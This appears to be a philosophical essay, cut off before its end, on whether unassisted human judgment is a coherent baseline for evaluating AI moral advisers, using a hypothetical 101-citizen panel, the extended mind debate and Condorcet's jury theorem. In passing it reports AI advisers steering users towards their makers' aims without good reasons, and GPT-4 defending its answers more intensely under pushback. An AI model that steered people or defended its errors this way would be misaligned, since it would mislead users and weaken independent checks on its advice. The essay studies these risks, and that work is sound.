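# Whether Unassisted Human Judgment Is a Coherent Baseline

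## What the baseline is for and what counts as assistance

A baseline is the condition against which researchers compare another. In many drug trials, it is the group of patients who receive the existing treatment. In arguments over whether people should use artificial intelligence to work out their moral and political views, the usual baseline is "unassisted" human judgment, meaning whatever people would have concluded without a machine's advice. But people have always reached such conclusions with the help of books, teachers, friends, priests, newspapers and parliaments, so it is unclear what an unassisted judgment would be, or why a judgment made with a library and a philosophy professor should count as unassisted when one made with a chatbot does not.

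### The long reflection and its advisers

The question matters most to people who hope for a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible decisions. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted the idea. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, describes a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. *For A Deep Reflection*, by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues for a long reflection on the grounds that people who had settled the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that the present generation has no good reason to think itself the first without a comparable blind spot.

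Supporters of a long reflection have never agreed on how long it should last. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, has a topic page called *Long reflection* that collects proposals ranging from centuries to a million years. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea entirely in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, on Overcoming Bias. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges 2026) contrasts MacAskill's 2018 picture of perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years with the weeks or months that some thinkers in the field now take seriously. The shorter estimate assumes that AI systems do most of the reflecting. An earlier Forethought essay, which Torges quotes, gives thousands of years if human decision-makers want to go through the whole process themselves, and perhaps only months if they defer to AI advisers.

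An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult when forming moral or political judgments. Ordinary chatbots already fill this role. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people go to AI for advice on how to act and for political information. Philosophers have also proposed systems designed to be advisers. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) mentions advisers that correct a user's biases, question the user as Socrates did, or make the moral decision for the user.

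The worry about all of them is steering, which is influence that moves people's conclusions towards the aims of an adviser or its maker without giving them good reasons. Landes and colleagues distinguish changing your mind because you weighed a reason and found it good from changing it because the adviser said so. Their experiments suggest that the second happens a good deal. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), yet the advice moved them equally under either label. In another experiment, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons, though patently absurd reasons may have weakened it. These were studies of persuasion in which no company with an agenda stood behind the advice, so they suggest that steering would be easy but don't show that anyone is doing it.

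Asking the adviser to justify its answers may not help much either. Dylan Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports a study in which 72 consultants tried to check answers from GPT-4, now an old model. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely its replies defended the original answers. One recommendation was to check AI output outside the chat.

Applied to a whole society instead of a consulting firm, that recommendation becomes the proposal to keep some human deliberation free of AI. If everyone forms their views with the same few AI advisers, no one is left who can check those views independently.

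Human judgment that AI has not already shaped is useful even in a plan to hand decisions over to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for eventually giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, because they could be wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and because people told the right moral answer would often ignore it. But it also says AI systems should pass tests before any handover, and one suggested test is to ask professional philosophers whether the systems do philosophy better than the best humans. That test would show little if the philosophers had formed their standards by talking to those same systems.

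### A panel of 101 citizens

Suppose a government convenes 101 citizens and asks them whether much of the future's resources should go to creating more happy lives. These might be the lives of humans or of the digital minds that Bentham's Bulldog imagines filling distant regions of space.

Philosophers disagree about this question. Totalism measures the value of a population by its total welfare. Critical-level views first subtract a threshold from each life's welfare, so a life below the threshold makes the world worse even if the person is mildly happy. If *N* people each have welfare *w* and the threshold is *c*, the population's value is *N* × *w* under totalism and *N* × (*w* − *c*) under a critical-level view.

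Suppose the threshold is 1. Plan A creates ten billion lives with welfare 0.5, and plan B creates one billion lives with welfare 4. The totalist scores A at 5 billion and B at 4 billion, and so picks A. The critical-level theorist scores A at minus 5 billion and B at 3 billion, and so picks B and would rather create nobody than carry out A. A panel member with a person-affecting view, which holds roughly that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists in any case, may see no reason to do either. According to the essay on handing over, a critical-level theorist's ideal world might contain about 1% of the available value, as a totalist counts it. The choice of theory therefore matters a great deal, and the panel has no agreed test for which one is right.

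Suppose 64 members of one such panel vote yes with an AI adviser, and 45 members of another vote yes without one. The meaning of the 19-vote gap depends on the purpose of the second panel.

### Four purposes

For someone who wants to detect steering, the gap is only a reason to look closer. The adviser may have nudged its panel towards its maker's view, or it may have supplied an excellent argument that the other panel never came across. Equal votes would not rule out steering either, since steering could cancel a shift that good arguments would otherwise have produced. A baseline for this purpose must be independent of the adviser and its maker, but the people in it can have had other help. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a test that compares conversations with an AI to deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies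 balanced materials and questions experts. The warning sign is that the AI moves people in the opposite direction from the polls.

The EU's AI Act already relies on a comparison of this kind. As Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Article 5(1)(a) forbids manipulative techniques that lead people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person might have read or heard.

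A second group of people want to know whether AI help improves judgment. For example, the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) reports an experiment that gave decision-making scenarios to about 2,000 adults in Britain and 2,000 in the United States, each randomly assigned to one of four versions. The baseline group had no LLM. In the second version, participants could click to open an assistant called Pip. In the third, Pip was easier to reach, and in the fourth, it also encouraged them to reflect.

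Such a baseline answers one of several questions. Tappin describes two experiments on beliefs about American crime rates and vaccine safety, in which some people explored the topic with ChatGPT, some searched the internet, and some did nothing. The chatbot users ended up with more accurate beliefs than the people who did nothing, but there was no detectable difference between them and the people who searched. The models were from a few years ago, and newer ones may do better, but the measured benefit of AI help still depends on the comparison, and Tappin holds that neither comparison is correct in itself. The citizens' panel has a further problem, because beliefs about population ethics, unlike beliefs about crime rates, can't be checked against known answers. The 19 votes therefore cannot show that either panel judged better. At most, an assessor could ask whether members understood the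 arguments, whether their views were consistent, and whether they still held them a year later.

The third purpose is to preserve people's ability to judge without AI. Landes and colleagues list the loss of this ability among the dangers of AI moral advice. If the AI advisers later fail, or turn out to have been steering people all along, somebody has to be able to notice and carry on without them. A society with this aim needs enough people who keep practising, even if the assisted and unassisted panels vote exactly alike. How much help they may have depends on the skill in question. Members who read opposing books and argue about them practise weighing reasons, but not recall or inventing arguments from nothing.

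Finally, some people want conclusions to be recognisably people's own. Torges argues for this by distinguishing two meanings of "reflection". One is learning, or coming to more accurate beliefs, which AI can speed up enormously. The other is becoming, or changing what one values, which happens only through living and thinking one's way there. An AI system could simulate all 101 members, run them through ten years of thought, and report that 80 of them would end up voting yes. On Torges's account, the report would settle nothing and would only be one more thing for the members to consider. There are many ways to idealise a person's reflection, they may give different results, and choosing among them is itself a choice about values. Being told what one would eventually conclude also doesn't change one's values.

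This argument still allows AI a role. Torges would let it act as a mentor, coach or friend. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, is stricter, limiting AI to the exploratory stage in which people look for ideas and leaving the justification of a moral conclusion to humans. Removing AI also does not make a conclusion one's own, and a panel that copied the visiting professor would fail this standard without using any AI. Landes and colleagues note that philosophers object in the same way to someone who thinks eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so.

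### What counts as assistance

Assistance here means any source outside a person's head that shapes a judgment while they are making it. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, describes AI as the latest in a series of tools that includes writing, mathematics, calculators and computers. For moral and political judgment, a rough order would be language and schooling, notes, books, discussion, experts, news media, search engines, AI summaries and conversational AI advisers.

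The order is loosely based on how much of the work the aid does at the moment of judging. A note reminds people of their own thoughts, while a book gives every reader the same thoughts from someone else. A search engine selects material in response to a person's query, a summary also saves them the reading, and an adviser composes an argument for them and responds to their replies. The order breaks down in places. Friends and experts also respond to replies, and a persuasive friend may do more of someone's thinking than a search engine does. Language and schooling fit awkwardly at the other end, since people bring them to the task and no organiser can take them away.

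Three baselines allow different items on this list. A strictly unaided baseline is judgment with no outside source during the task. A human-only baseline allows books, experts, discussion and institutions but not AI. A good-process baseline is judgment reached under conditions the organisers choose for qualities such as balance and accuracy, whatever tools those conditions include. The table shows what the 101 citizens could use under each baseline.

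| Kind of assistance | Strictly unaided | Human-only | Good-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and schooling | Always present | Always present | Always present |
| Their own notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Books on population ethics | No | Yes | Yes, if the selection is balanced |
| Discussion with other members | No | Yes | Yes, with a moderator who keeps it fair |
| A philosopher who takes questions | No | Yes | Yes, alongside one who disagrees |
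| News coverage | No | Yes | Yes, if accurate |
| A search engine | No | Doubtful | Yes, if its results are reliable |
| An AI summary of the briefing papers | No | No | Yes, if it passes checks for accuracy and balance |
| A conversational AI adviser | No | No | Yes, on the terms that apply to the philosophers |

In the strictly unaided column, the 101 panel members may not speak to one another, so they no longer work as a panel and each fills in a ballot alone. The entry for search engines in the human-only column is doubtful because many search engines now show an AI summary above the links.

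Any comparison also has background resources, the help available in every condition, including the baseline. If one panel has books, experts and an AI adviser and the other has only books and experts, the books and experts are background, and the comparison isolates what the adviser adds to them. If the second panel is replaced with 101 lone voters who have neither, the comparison also attributes the effects of the books and experts to the adviser.

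### Three questions about coherence

Someone who calls unassisted judgment an incoherent baseline may have any of three complaints in mind.

- *Can anyone define it?* A definition has to say of each kind of help whether it is in or out, and the search engine shows that "no AI" does not do so by itself.
- *Can anyone carry it out?* An organiser may know exactly what the rule excludes and still be unable to enforce it, for instance if the philosopher who addresses the panel prepared the talk with a chatbot.
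- *Does it deserve special standing?* A baseline that is clear and workable may still have no claim to be the natural or authentic condition of human thought. A preference for it may be mere attachment to how things are now, a suspicion that philosophers probe with a check called the reversal test.

Not every purpose requires a yes to every question. The panel that meets to detect steering needs a rule and a way to enforce it, but it does not need special standing, because its 45 votes are only compared with the other panel's 64 and bind nobody. Anyone who wants those 45 votes to overrule the 64 has to explain why the panel without AI reached the better conclusion, or the one that more truly belongs to the people who will live with it.

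## Whether any human judgment is unaided

The strictly unaided baseline leaves each of the 101 citizens alone with a ballot, without notes or books. Some philosophers and psychologists would say that even these citizens have help in judging. They hold that a person's tools can be part of their mind, most knowledge rests on trust in other people, culture builds the abilities people think with, and believing well depends mainly on good surroundings. If they are right, a panel without AI lacks only one of thousands of aids, so it is inaccurate to call it "unassisted".

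### Otto's notebook

The claim about tools threatens the definition of assistance itself, because that definition puts a boundary at the head. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the boundary is in the wrong place. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players must work out whether a falling shape will fit a slot. Players can rotate the shape in their imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time needed to select the button. They often press it to find out whether the shape fits, and not just to put it in position. If a player had a brain implant that rotated images as fast as the computer does, it would be odd to deny that the implant's work was part of that player's thinking. The button does the same work. It is outside the skull,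 but that can't settle whether the skull is the boundary.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers draw from their examples a rule that later writers call the parity principle. Suppose part of the world does something during a task that we would unhesitatingly call part of the person's thinking if it happened in the head. Then it is part of the person's thinking even though it happens outside the head.

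Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends this from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and they think Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. If a twin with the same body and brain as Otto had mistakenly written down 51st Street, the twin would believe something different and walk somewhere different.

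Not every written record qualifies. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: he rarely acts without it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he trusts that information automatically when he finds it, and he wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. The table applies all four conditions to two sources that panel members might use.

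| Condition | Otto's notebook | A philosopher who visits the panel | An AI adviser that a member has used daily for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without it | Yes | No | Yes, for a heavy user |
| Access is easy | Yes | Only during the visit | Yes |
| Trust is automatic | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, if the member has stopped checking |
| The person accepted the content earlier | Yes | No | No, if the answer is new |

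Under the trust condition, an adviser comes closer to being part of someone's mind the less that person checks it, but anyone worried about steering would want to prevent such unchecked reliance. Calling the adviser part of the member's mind would not make its influence any better. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what he read if someone had tampered with the notebook, and they leave the question open.

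A chatbot differs most from a notebook in the last row, because it composes sentences its user has never considered, whereas Otto gets back only what he put in. Clark extended his argument to generative AI in 2025, and others have looked for a new category. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for creative work between what a person steers from within and what an outside process contributes. A 2026 paper on gifted students, *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, also draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which looks at how thinking is divided among people, objects and established practices. With that theory, one can describe how an adviser changes the division of labour on the panel without deciding whose mind the adviser belongs to.

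### The pencil and the mathematician

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole argument rests on a mistake. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that a thing is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerve cells release chemicals that make a muscle contract, yet the cells are not part of the muscle, and the release is not part of the contraction. Adams and Aizawa add that if constant use and implicit trust were enough, a rock could be part of someone's memory.

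Adams and Aizawa think that a theory of the mind needs a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that makes a process thinking wherever it happens. Their candidate is content that doesn't derive from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, and the ink in Otto's notebook gets its meaning the same way. Nobody had to agree on what a pattern in Inga's brain would mean. They also argue that brains process information on different principles from tools, and that this is why a brain can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while a DVD player or a personal computer can't.

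That last piece of evidence is weaker now that machines write essays, recognise faces and drive cars. Adams and Aizawa could still reply that machines do so on principles of their own, and that the principles are what interest them, but the list of tasks is no longer enough to show the difference. Their point about conventional meaning doesn't depend on the list. However, they concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their mark of the cognitive is also a proposal.

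Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, treats much of the quarrel as a failure of communication. His main complaint, in a passage that Aizawa quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), is that it is almost unintelligible to ask whether a part of a thinker is itself cognitive. A single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4, any more than a pencil does. The system that the neuron belongs to does the thinking, and the question is whether the pencil belongs to such a system.

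This answers the joke, because nobody has to believe that pencils think, but it leaves open how to tell which things belong to the system. Parity alone doesn't help, since a sceptic can reverse it and argue that if we would refuse to call a process thinking when it happened on paper, we should also refuse when it happens in the head. Which version people find natural will depend on whether they already accept Otto's notebook as part of his mind. There is also a position in between, embedded cognition, which *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts with the extended mind. Its supporters agree that thinkers rely on their environment but deny that any of it is literally part of the mind.

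Someone who needs a baseline can leave this dispute unresolved, because both sides agree that Otto would be less competent without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers liken the loss to removing part of his brain. Saying that he would be less competent requires comparing Otto with and without the notebook, and their Tetris figures likewise compare players who use the button with players who don't. Their argument for the extended mind therefore depends on being able to identify the unaided case.

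It does change the description of that case. If the notebook is part of Otto, an organiser who confiscates it at the door comes closer to injuring him than to taking away a convenience. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. An organiser with someone like Otto on the panel would have good reason to let him keep the notebook, and the rule "no outside source" would then need an exception.

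### Ninety-nine authors

Even people who never write anything down depend on others for most of what they know. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that the beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson who has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim also has good reasons to believe it, even without being able to follow the evidence. In Hardwig's words, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

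Experts are not self-sufficient either. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then divided into five groups for the analysis. One group spent about 60 person-years on about a third of the data. The team isolated 47 events of the kind it was looking for out of 300,000 interesting ones. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper was produced, and none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or the knower in such cases is the community rather than any single member.

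The same holds for ordinary beliefs about science, history and current events. *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* challenges readers to explain how anyone could have come by such beliefs without trusting other people. Even members of the citizens' panel who fill in their ballots alone take much on trust, including how many people are alive now, whether other stars have planets, and whether engineers might one day build digital minds.

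A member may need to trust astronomers about planets without having any comparable reason to trust a philosopher on the ballot question of whether plan A is better than plan B. Hardwig restricts his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and he refers to a separate article of his for moral reasoning, which he discusses there as a dialogue among presumed equals. He also grants that when even the best experts disagree, laypeople have nobody to defer to and must suspend judgment or settle on a belief in some way that isn't rational. Population ethics looks like such a case, since the specialists divide into totalists, critical-level theorists and defenders of person-affecting views. Moral philosophers do seem to be experts in the arguments even if they disagree about the answer, which is a reason to ask them what the arguments are but not to adopt their conclusions.

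Hardwig also leaves room for thinking alone. He condemns only independence "across the board", which would leave a person with crude and untested beliefs, and he says that he can and does choose where to establish his independence. A panel that works out one question for itself, while taking the rest of its knowledge from others, is consistent with his argument.

### Abilities that culture builds

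Hardwig's argument concerns what people know, while the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and the philosopher Kim Sterelny study the abilities people use to find things out. Reading is the easiest case. Children have to be taught to read, but an adult who has the skill can't look at a printed word without reading it. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes argues that people acquire several of the most distinctive human abilities in much this way, including imitation and the understanding of other minds. Sterelny has stressed apprenticeship, in which adults arrange a child's surroundings so that skills pass from one generation to the next. *From computers to cultivation* describes a similar view, in which written language and other material culture are central to producing the modern human mind.

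How much of this to accept is disputed. Nativists hold that infants get so little instruction that their genes must supply the abilities all humans share. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) reports Heyes's reply that infants have ample opportunities to learn. The argument about baselines doesn't need her strongest claims, because people plainly learn literacy, arithmetic and the concept of a population's total welfare from others. An organiser who could strip a citizen of everything that came from other people would not find a purer judge underneath, because that citizen couldn't read the ballot.

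Clark pointed out that people can solve logic problems by picturing overlapping circles, and that the overlap gets its meaning from social convention. He suggested that a convention is therefore at work inside the head. Adams and Aizawa reply that this confuses the history of a thought with what the thought consists of. Nobody would have that mental image without the convention, just as nobody would have mental images of cars if no one had invented the car.

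### The tampered map

Levy's argument bears most directly on judgment because it concerns how people weigh evidence on disputed questions. He asks why some people reject climate science or vaccines, and he disputes the usual answer that they reason badly. He compares them to a tourist who reasons well but gets lost because pranksters have altered the map from the tourist office. People who accept climate science and people who deny it both defer to those they trust, but only the first group happens to trust reliable sources.

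Levy illustrates how little individuals can do alone with a book he came across that denies that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Its author had a doctorate in atmospheric science and publications in reputable journals. Levy knew the book was wrong but couldn't say why. To refute it himself, he would have had to start with school mathematics, and he guessed that he would then need hundreds of hours in the technical literature. Experts also often make mistakes just outside their own subject, though Levy grants that they often keep an edge over novices. The writer Naomi Wolf based a 2019 book on her Oxford doctorate and had a human rights lawyer check her reading of the law. She still thought "death recorded" in nineteenth-century court records meant that an execution had taken place, when it meant a nominal death sentence that nobody carried out.

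Levy concludes from such cases that "unaided individual cognition is highly unreliable". By this he means that people do badly when they try to assess the evidence themselves instead of deferring to the right authorities. He imagines himself using Google, Wikipedia and textbooks, which would count as aided judgment under the strictly unaided baseline. His argument against trusting unaided thinking also presupposes that there is such a thing, since nobody can call a thing unreliable without some way of identifying it.

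The evidence is of mixed quality, as Levy admits. Much of it comes from social and political psychology, where many well-known findings have failed to replicate. Researchers who tried to repeat 100 published psychology experiments reproduced fewer than half of the results. The example of the climate book doesn't rest on experiments, so this problem doesn't affect it.

Levy's argument applies less well to the panel. He holds that people should defer to a scientific consensus once all the relevant disciplines have tested it over a long period. Climate science meets this standard, but research on COVID-19 did not when he was writing early in the pandemic, and population ethics falls far short of it. Even for COVID-19, he doubted that individuals would do better by making up their own minds, but his reason for deferring to a particular body of opinion doesn't apply to population ethics.

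Levy also suggests that some steering gives people reasons. He thinks a person whose friends ignore climate change has a genuine reason to worry less about it, though a weak one and in this case misleading. By the same reasoning, a citizen who accepts an adviser's conclusion without hearing an argument may be responding sensibly to the adviser's record. Landes and colleagues found that unexplained advice moved people as much as advice with good reasons. Levy need not consider that irrational if the adviser is reliable. If the adviser is unreliable, reasoning more carefully from the same advice will not help.

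### Help before the task and help during it

The arguments so far do not distinguish between two kinds of help. Formative help, such as a teacher or a childhood language, shaped a person before the task began. Occasional help, such as an open book or a friend's remark, reaches the person during the task. Clark and Chalmers draw a similar distinction between features of the environment that are "distal and historical" and those that are "in the loop" at the moment of thinking. They also give a way to tell the two apart. If someone changes the address in Otto's notebook this morning, he walks to a different street this afternoon, but Inga still walks to 53rd Street if someone burns the guidebook from which she learned the address years ago.

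The distinction can be put in symbols. Let *J*(*F*, *O*) be the verdict of a person with formation *F* who receives occasional help *O*. The effect of an AI adviser on that person is

*J*(*F*, adviser) − *J*(*F*, none).

Heyes and Sterelny give excellent reasons to think that *F* is never empty, and Hardwig's argument is also mostly about *F*. These arguments do not imply that *O* is never empty. The difference above is well defined as long as *F* is the same in both terms. An organiser cannot put the same person through both conditions for the first time, but randomly assigning citizens to panels makes the panels' formations similar, apart from chance differences.

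People rely on this distinction when they set closed-book examinations. Examiners want to find out what students can do with what they have already learned from others, so they only need to prevent outside help during the examination. Opponents of the dependence argument can define strictly unaided judgment in the same way, as judgment made without consulting any outside source during the task, whatever happened earlier. In an MIT study of essay writing, the group that worked without any tools met a standard of this kind.

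Clark and Chalmers call something like this the "Naked Mind", a package of abilities that a person can bring to any task regardless of surroundings. They grant that the package is of interest in its own right but deny that it must stop at the skin. People count on their fingers, and engineers used to carry slide rules on their belts wherever they went. An exam can still have a usable rule for what counts as unaided, because an invigilator can take away an engineer's slide rule but not his memory. An implant would be harder to classify. If surgeons could not switch it off temporarily, the organisers would have to treat it as part of the person's formation.

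Levy cites a study of market traders in Marrakesh who chose between more and less charitable options. All of them chose the most charitable option while the call to prayer was audible, but fewer than half did 20 minutes after it ended. Other studies he cites found that belief in climate change rises in hot spells and falls in cold ones. The call to prayer and the weather count as assistance because they are outside a person's head and shape a judgment while it is being made. Even an examination cannot remove all assistance of this kind, because the room always has some temperature.

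The rule "no outside source of any kind" is not literally achievable, so the organisers treat the room as a background resource. They hold both panels in similar rooms on the same day and remove the sources that carry information or arguments about the question. This makes the baseline slightly less strict than the name "strictly unaided" suggests, but a person can follow the rule.

A worse problem arises when advisers have already become formative. Suppose the members of both panels have talked to the same AI adviser at home for two years. The panel without AI hands in its phones and casts 62 votes for creating more happy lives, and the panel that keeps the adviser casts 64. The two-vote gap correctly measures what the adviser added that day, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that the adviser had no influence on people's views, because that influence had moved into *F*. A closed-book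 rule can establish that a judgment was unaided on a particular occasion, but it can't establish that the judgment was independent of AI, and detecting steering requires that independence.

Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing, and they argue that brains learn, in childhood and training, to work with the tools around them. A closed-book ballot would show how the philosopher judges without her pen, which may tell us little about how she judges the rest of the year. Such a ballot is the right measure if the organisers want to know whether citizens can still reason when their tools fail, but the format looks like a handicap if they want the citizens' considered view about the future's resources. A member comparing ten billion lives at welfare 0.5 with one billion at welfare 4 shouldn't lose track of the question because she has to do the arithmetic in her head.

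### A knower who takes no one's word

Some admirers of unassisted thinking may mean something stronger than working without books for an hour. The *Introduction* to a volume of essays on epistemic autonomy, or thinking for oneself, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker on an extreme form of this ideal. Her supposed ideal knower "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Linda Zagzebski has described a similar figure, who demands a proof she can check herself and never believes anything on testimony.

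Fricker argued in 2006 that a human being who lived like this would be badly off. A person has one lifetime, one location and a limited mind, and can check almost nothing worth knowing without help. Suppose one of the 101 citizens tried it. She has never visited most countries, so she doesn't believe that billions of people live in them. She has no telescope good enough to find planets around other stars, so the proposal to settle them seems like fiction to her. She could still treat plans A and B as a puzzle about imaginary lives and decide which is better. But she couldn't judge whether much of the future's resources should go to such a plan, because she would have no opinion about what those resources are.

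The other 100 members, who vote alone and without reference materials, are in a far better position. They know about the countries and the planets because other people told them, and they can use that knowledge without asking anyone today. Fricker's argument is against self-reliance as a way of life, so it doesn't apply to an hour of it. It does remove one reason to admire the closed-book panel, because not consulting anyone during the vote brings its members no closer to an ideal worth reaching.

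### Small steps

A defender of the dependence argument may accept all of this and argue instead that help comes in degrees. A citizen who votes from memory is using what she once read. Letting her look at her notes on that reading is a small change, and letting her look at the book is another. A few more small changes, such as letting her ask a friend, use a search engine or read an AI summary, lead to a chatbot that discusses the question with her. Help doesn't obviously begin at any point along the way, so, on this argument, there is no difference between the citizen who votes from memory and the one who talks to the chatbot.

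The conclusion doesn't follow, because small differences can add up to large ones. Suppose nineteen small steps lead from a closed-book ballot to a long conversation with an AI adviser, and each step changes one vote to yes. No single step looks important, yet the yes votes on a panel of 101 rise from 45, a minority, to 64, a comfortable majority. Philosophers have long known this mistake from the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing grains one by one eventually leaves none.

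Even the people who did most to blur the boundary of the mind accept that the ends of a continuum can differ clearly. Clark and Chalmers discuss a person who consults a Filofax, a kind of personal organiser, only some of the time. They think the case for counting its contents among the person's beliefs weakens gradually as the person consults it less, and that there may be no answer in the middle, but that the central cases remain clear. *From computers to cultivation* likewise presents the extended mind as a way to reduce the prejudice in favour of processes inside the brain, and explicitly not as a way to abolish all distinctions between kinds of resource. It is hard to say where to put a line on the continuum, and whether anyone can justify a line that has no natural place, but that is no reason to think the ends are alike.

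The dependence argument does show that nobody can defend a vote cast without AI as coming from the voter alone, or as the natural state of human thought that AI then disturbs. A citizen who votes without AI still draws on parents, teachers, newspapers and philosophers who died centuries ago. If organisers want the vote without AI to count for more, they need another reason, such as the independence of the people who cast it.

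On this argument, every baseline also depends on its date. *F* for a citizen in 2026 includes the internet and perhaps some years of chatbot use, while for a citizen in 1926 it included neither. Closed-book panels from those two years would follow the same rule but measure different things, so we can't simply use one panel's result in place of the other's.

The fact that people have always depended on others doesn't mean they should be relaxed about depending on AI, and neither Hardwig nor Levy supports that inference. Hardwig asks for good reasons to think that the source has done the necessary inquiry, and Levy's tourist gets lost by trusting a bad map. The history of human dependence can't settle whether an AI adviser deserves trust on the question before the 101 citizens.

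## The case for drawing the line at AI

An organiser who lets the 101 citizens read books and question a philosopher, but bans chatbots, needs a reason other than that chatbots are outside the citizens' heads, because the philosopher is too. Supporters of the ban can point to six features of AI. One system can advise a large share of the population, and it can tailor its advice to each person. Its training gives it goals that its users can't see. It produces arguments faster than people can check them, nobody can fully inspect how it arrives at them, and no AI adviser has a long record. The evidence is much stronger for some of these features than for others, and different features support different rules.

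### One adviser for half the panel

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a result that shows why sharing an adviser can be dangerous. As *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states it, if each voter independently has a better-than-random chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

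Suppose that the panel's question has a right answer, and that each of the 101 members, judging independently, has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority is right if at least 51 members are right, and the chance of that is

*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 101. There is a shortcut. The expected number of right votes is 101 × 0.6, or 60.6. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that, is √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority fails only if the number of right votes falls to 50 or lower, about two standard deviations below what we expect, and this happens about 2% of the time. A panel of people who are each wrong 40% of the time is therefore right about 98% of the time, because their separate mistakes mostly cancel out.

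Now suppose that 50 members simply adopt the verdict of one adviser, who is right 70% of the time. Each of the 50 has improved their own chances. If the adviser is right, the panel has 50 right votes and needs only one more from the other 51 members, which is practically certain. If the adviser is wrong, all 51 of the others must be right, and the chance of that is 0.6^51, or about five in a trillion. So

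*P* ≈ 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The adviser has raised 50 people's chances of being right from 60% to 70% but lowered the panel's from 98% to 70%. To avoid making the panel less accurate, it would have to be right 98% of the time.

The damage comes from the 50 members sharing an adviser. The table varies only whom they consult, and the other 51 members stay the same. Every adviser is right 70% of the time, and different advisers make their mistakes independently.

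| Whom the 50 members follow | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 98% |
| One adviser, always | 70% |
| One adviser half the time, and otherwise their own judgment | 75% |
| Five advisers, with ten followers each | 90% |
| Fifty advisers, with one follower each | 99.9% |

People can choose among several chatbots, which might make 90% a more realistic figure than 70%, but the 90% depends on the five advisers making different mistakes. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and other Google researchers warn that systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives may produce a "monoculture" that frames problems and weighs evidence in the same way. If all five advisers make the same mistakes, the figure for the panel falls to 70%.

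In a very large electorate, one adviser's mistakes change the result only if enough voters follow that adviser. Let *s* be the share who do, and suppose the adviser is wrong and each of the other voters is right with probability 0.6. The majority is still right if (1 − *s*) × 0.6 is greater than 0.5, which means that *s* must be less than one sixth. Above that share, the majority is right only when the adviser is.

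The calculation above assumes that 50 people copy a verdict, but members who heard the same argument and each tested it for themselves might still make mostly separate mistakes. Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders doesn't easily rule independence in or out. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. Shared evidence can create this tension, since the panel's briefing papers make every member better informed, but an error in the papers could mislead all 101 at once.

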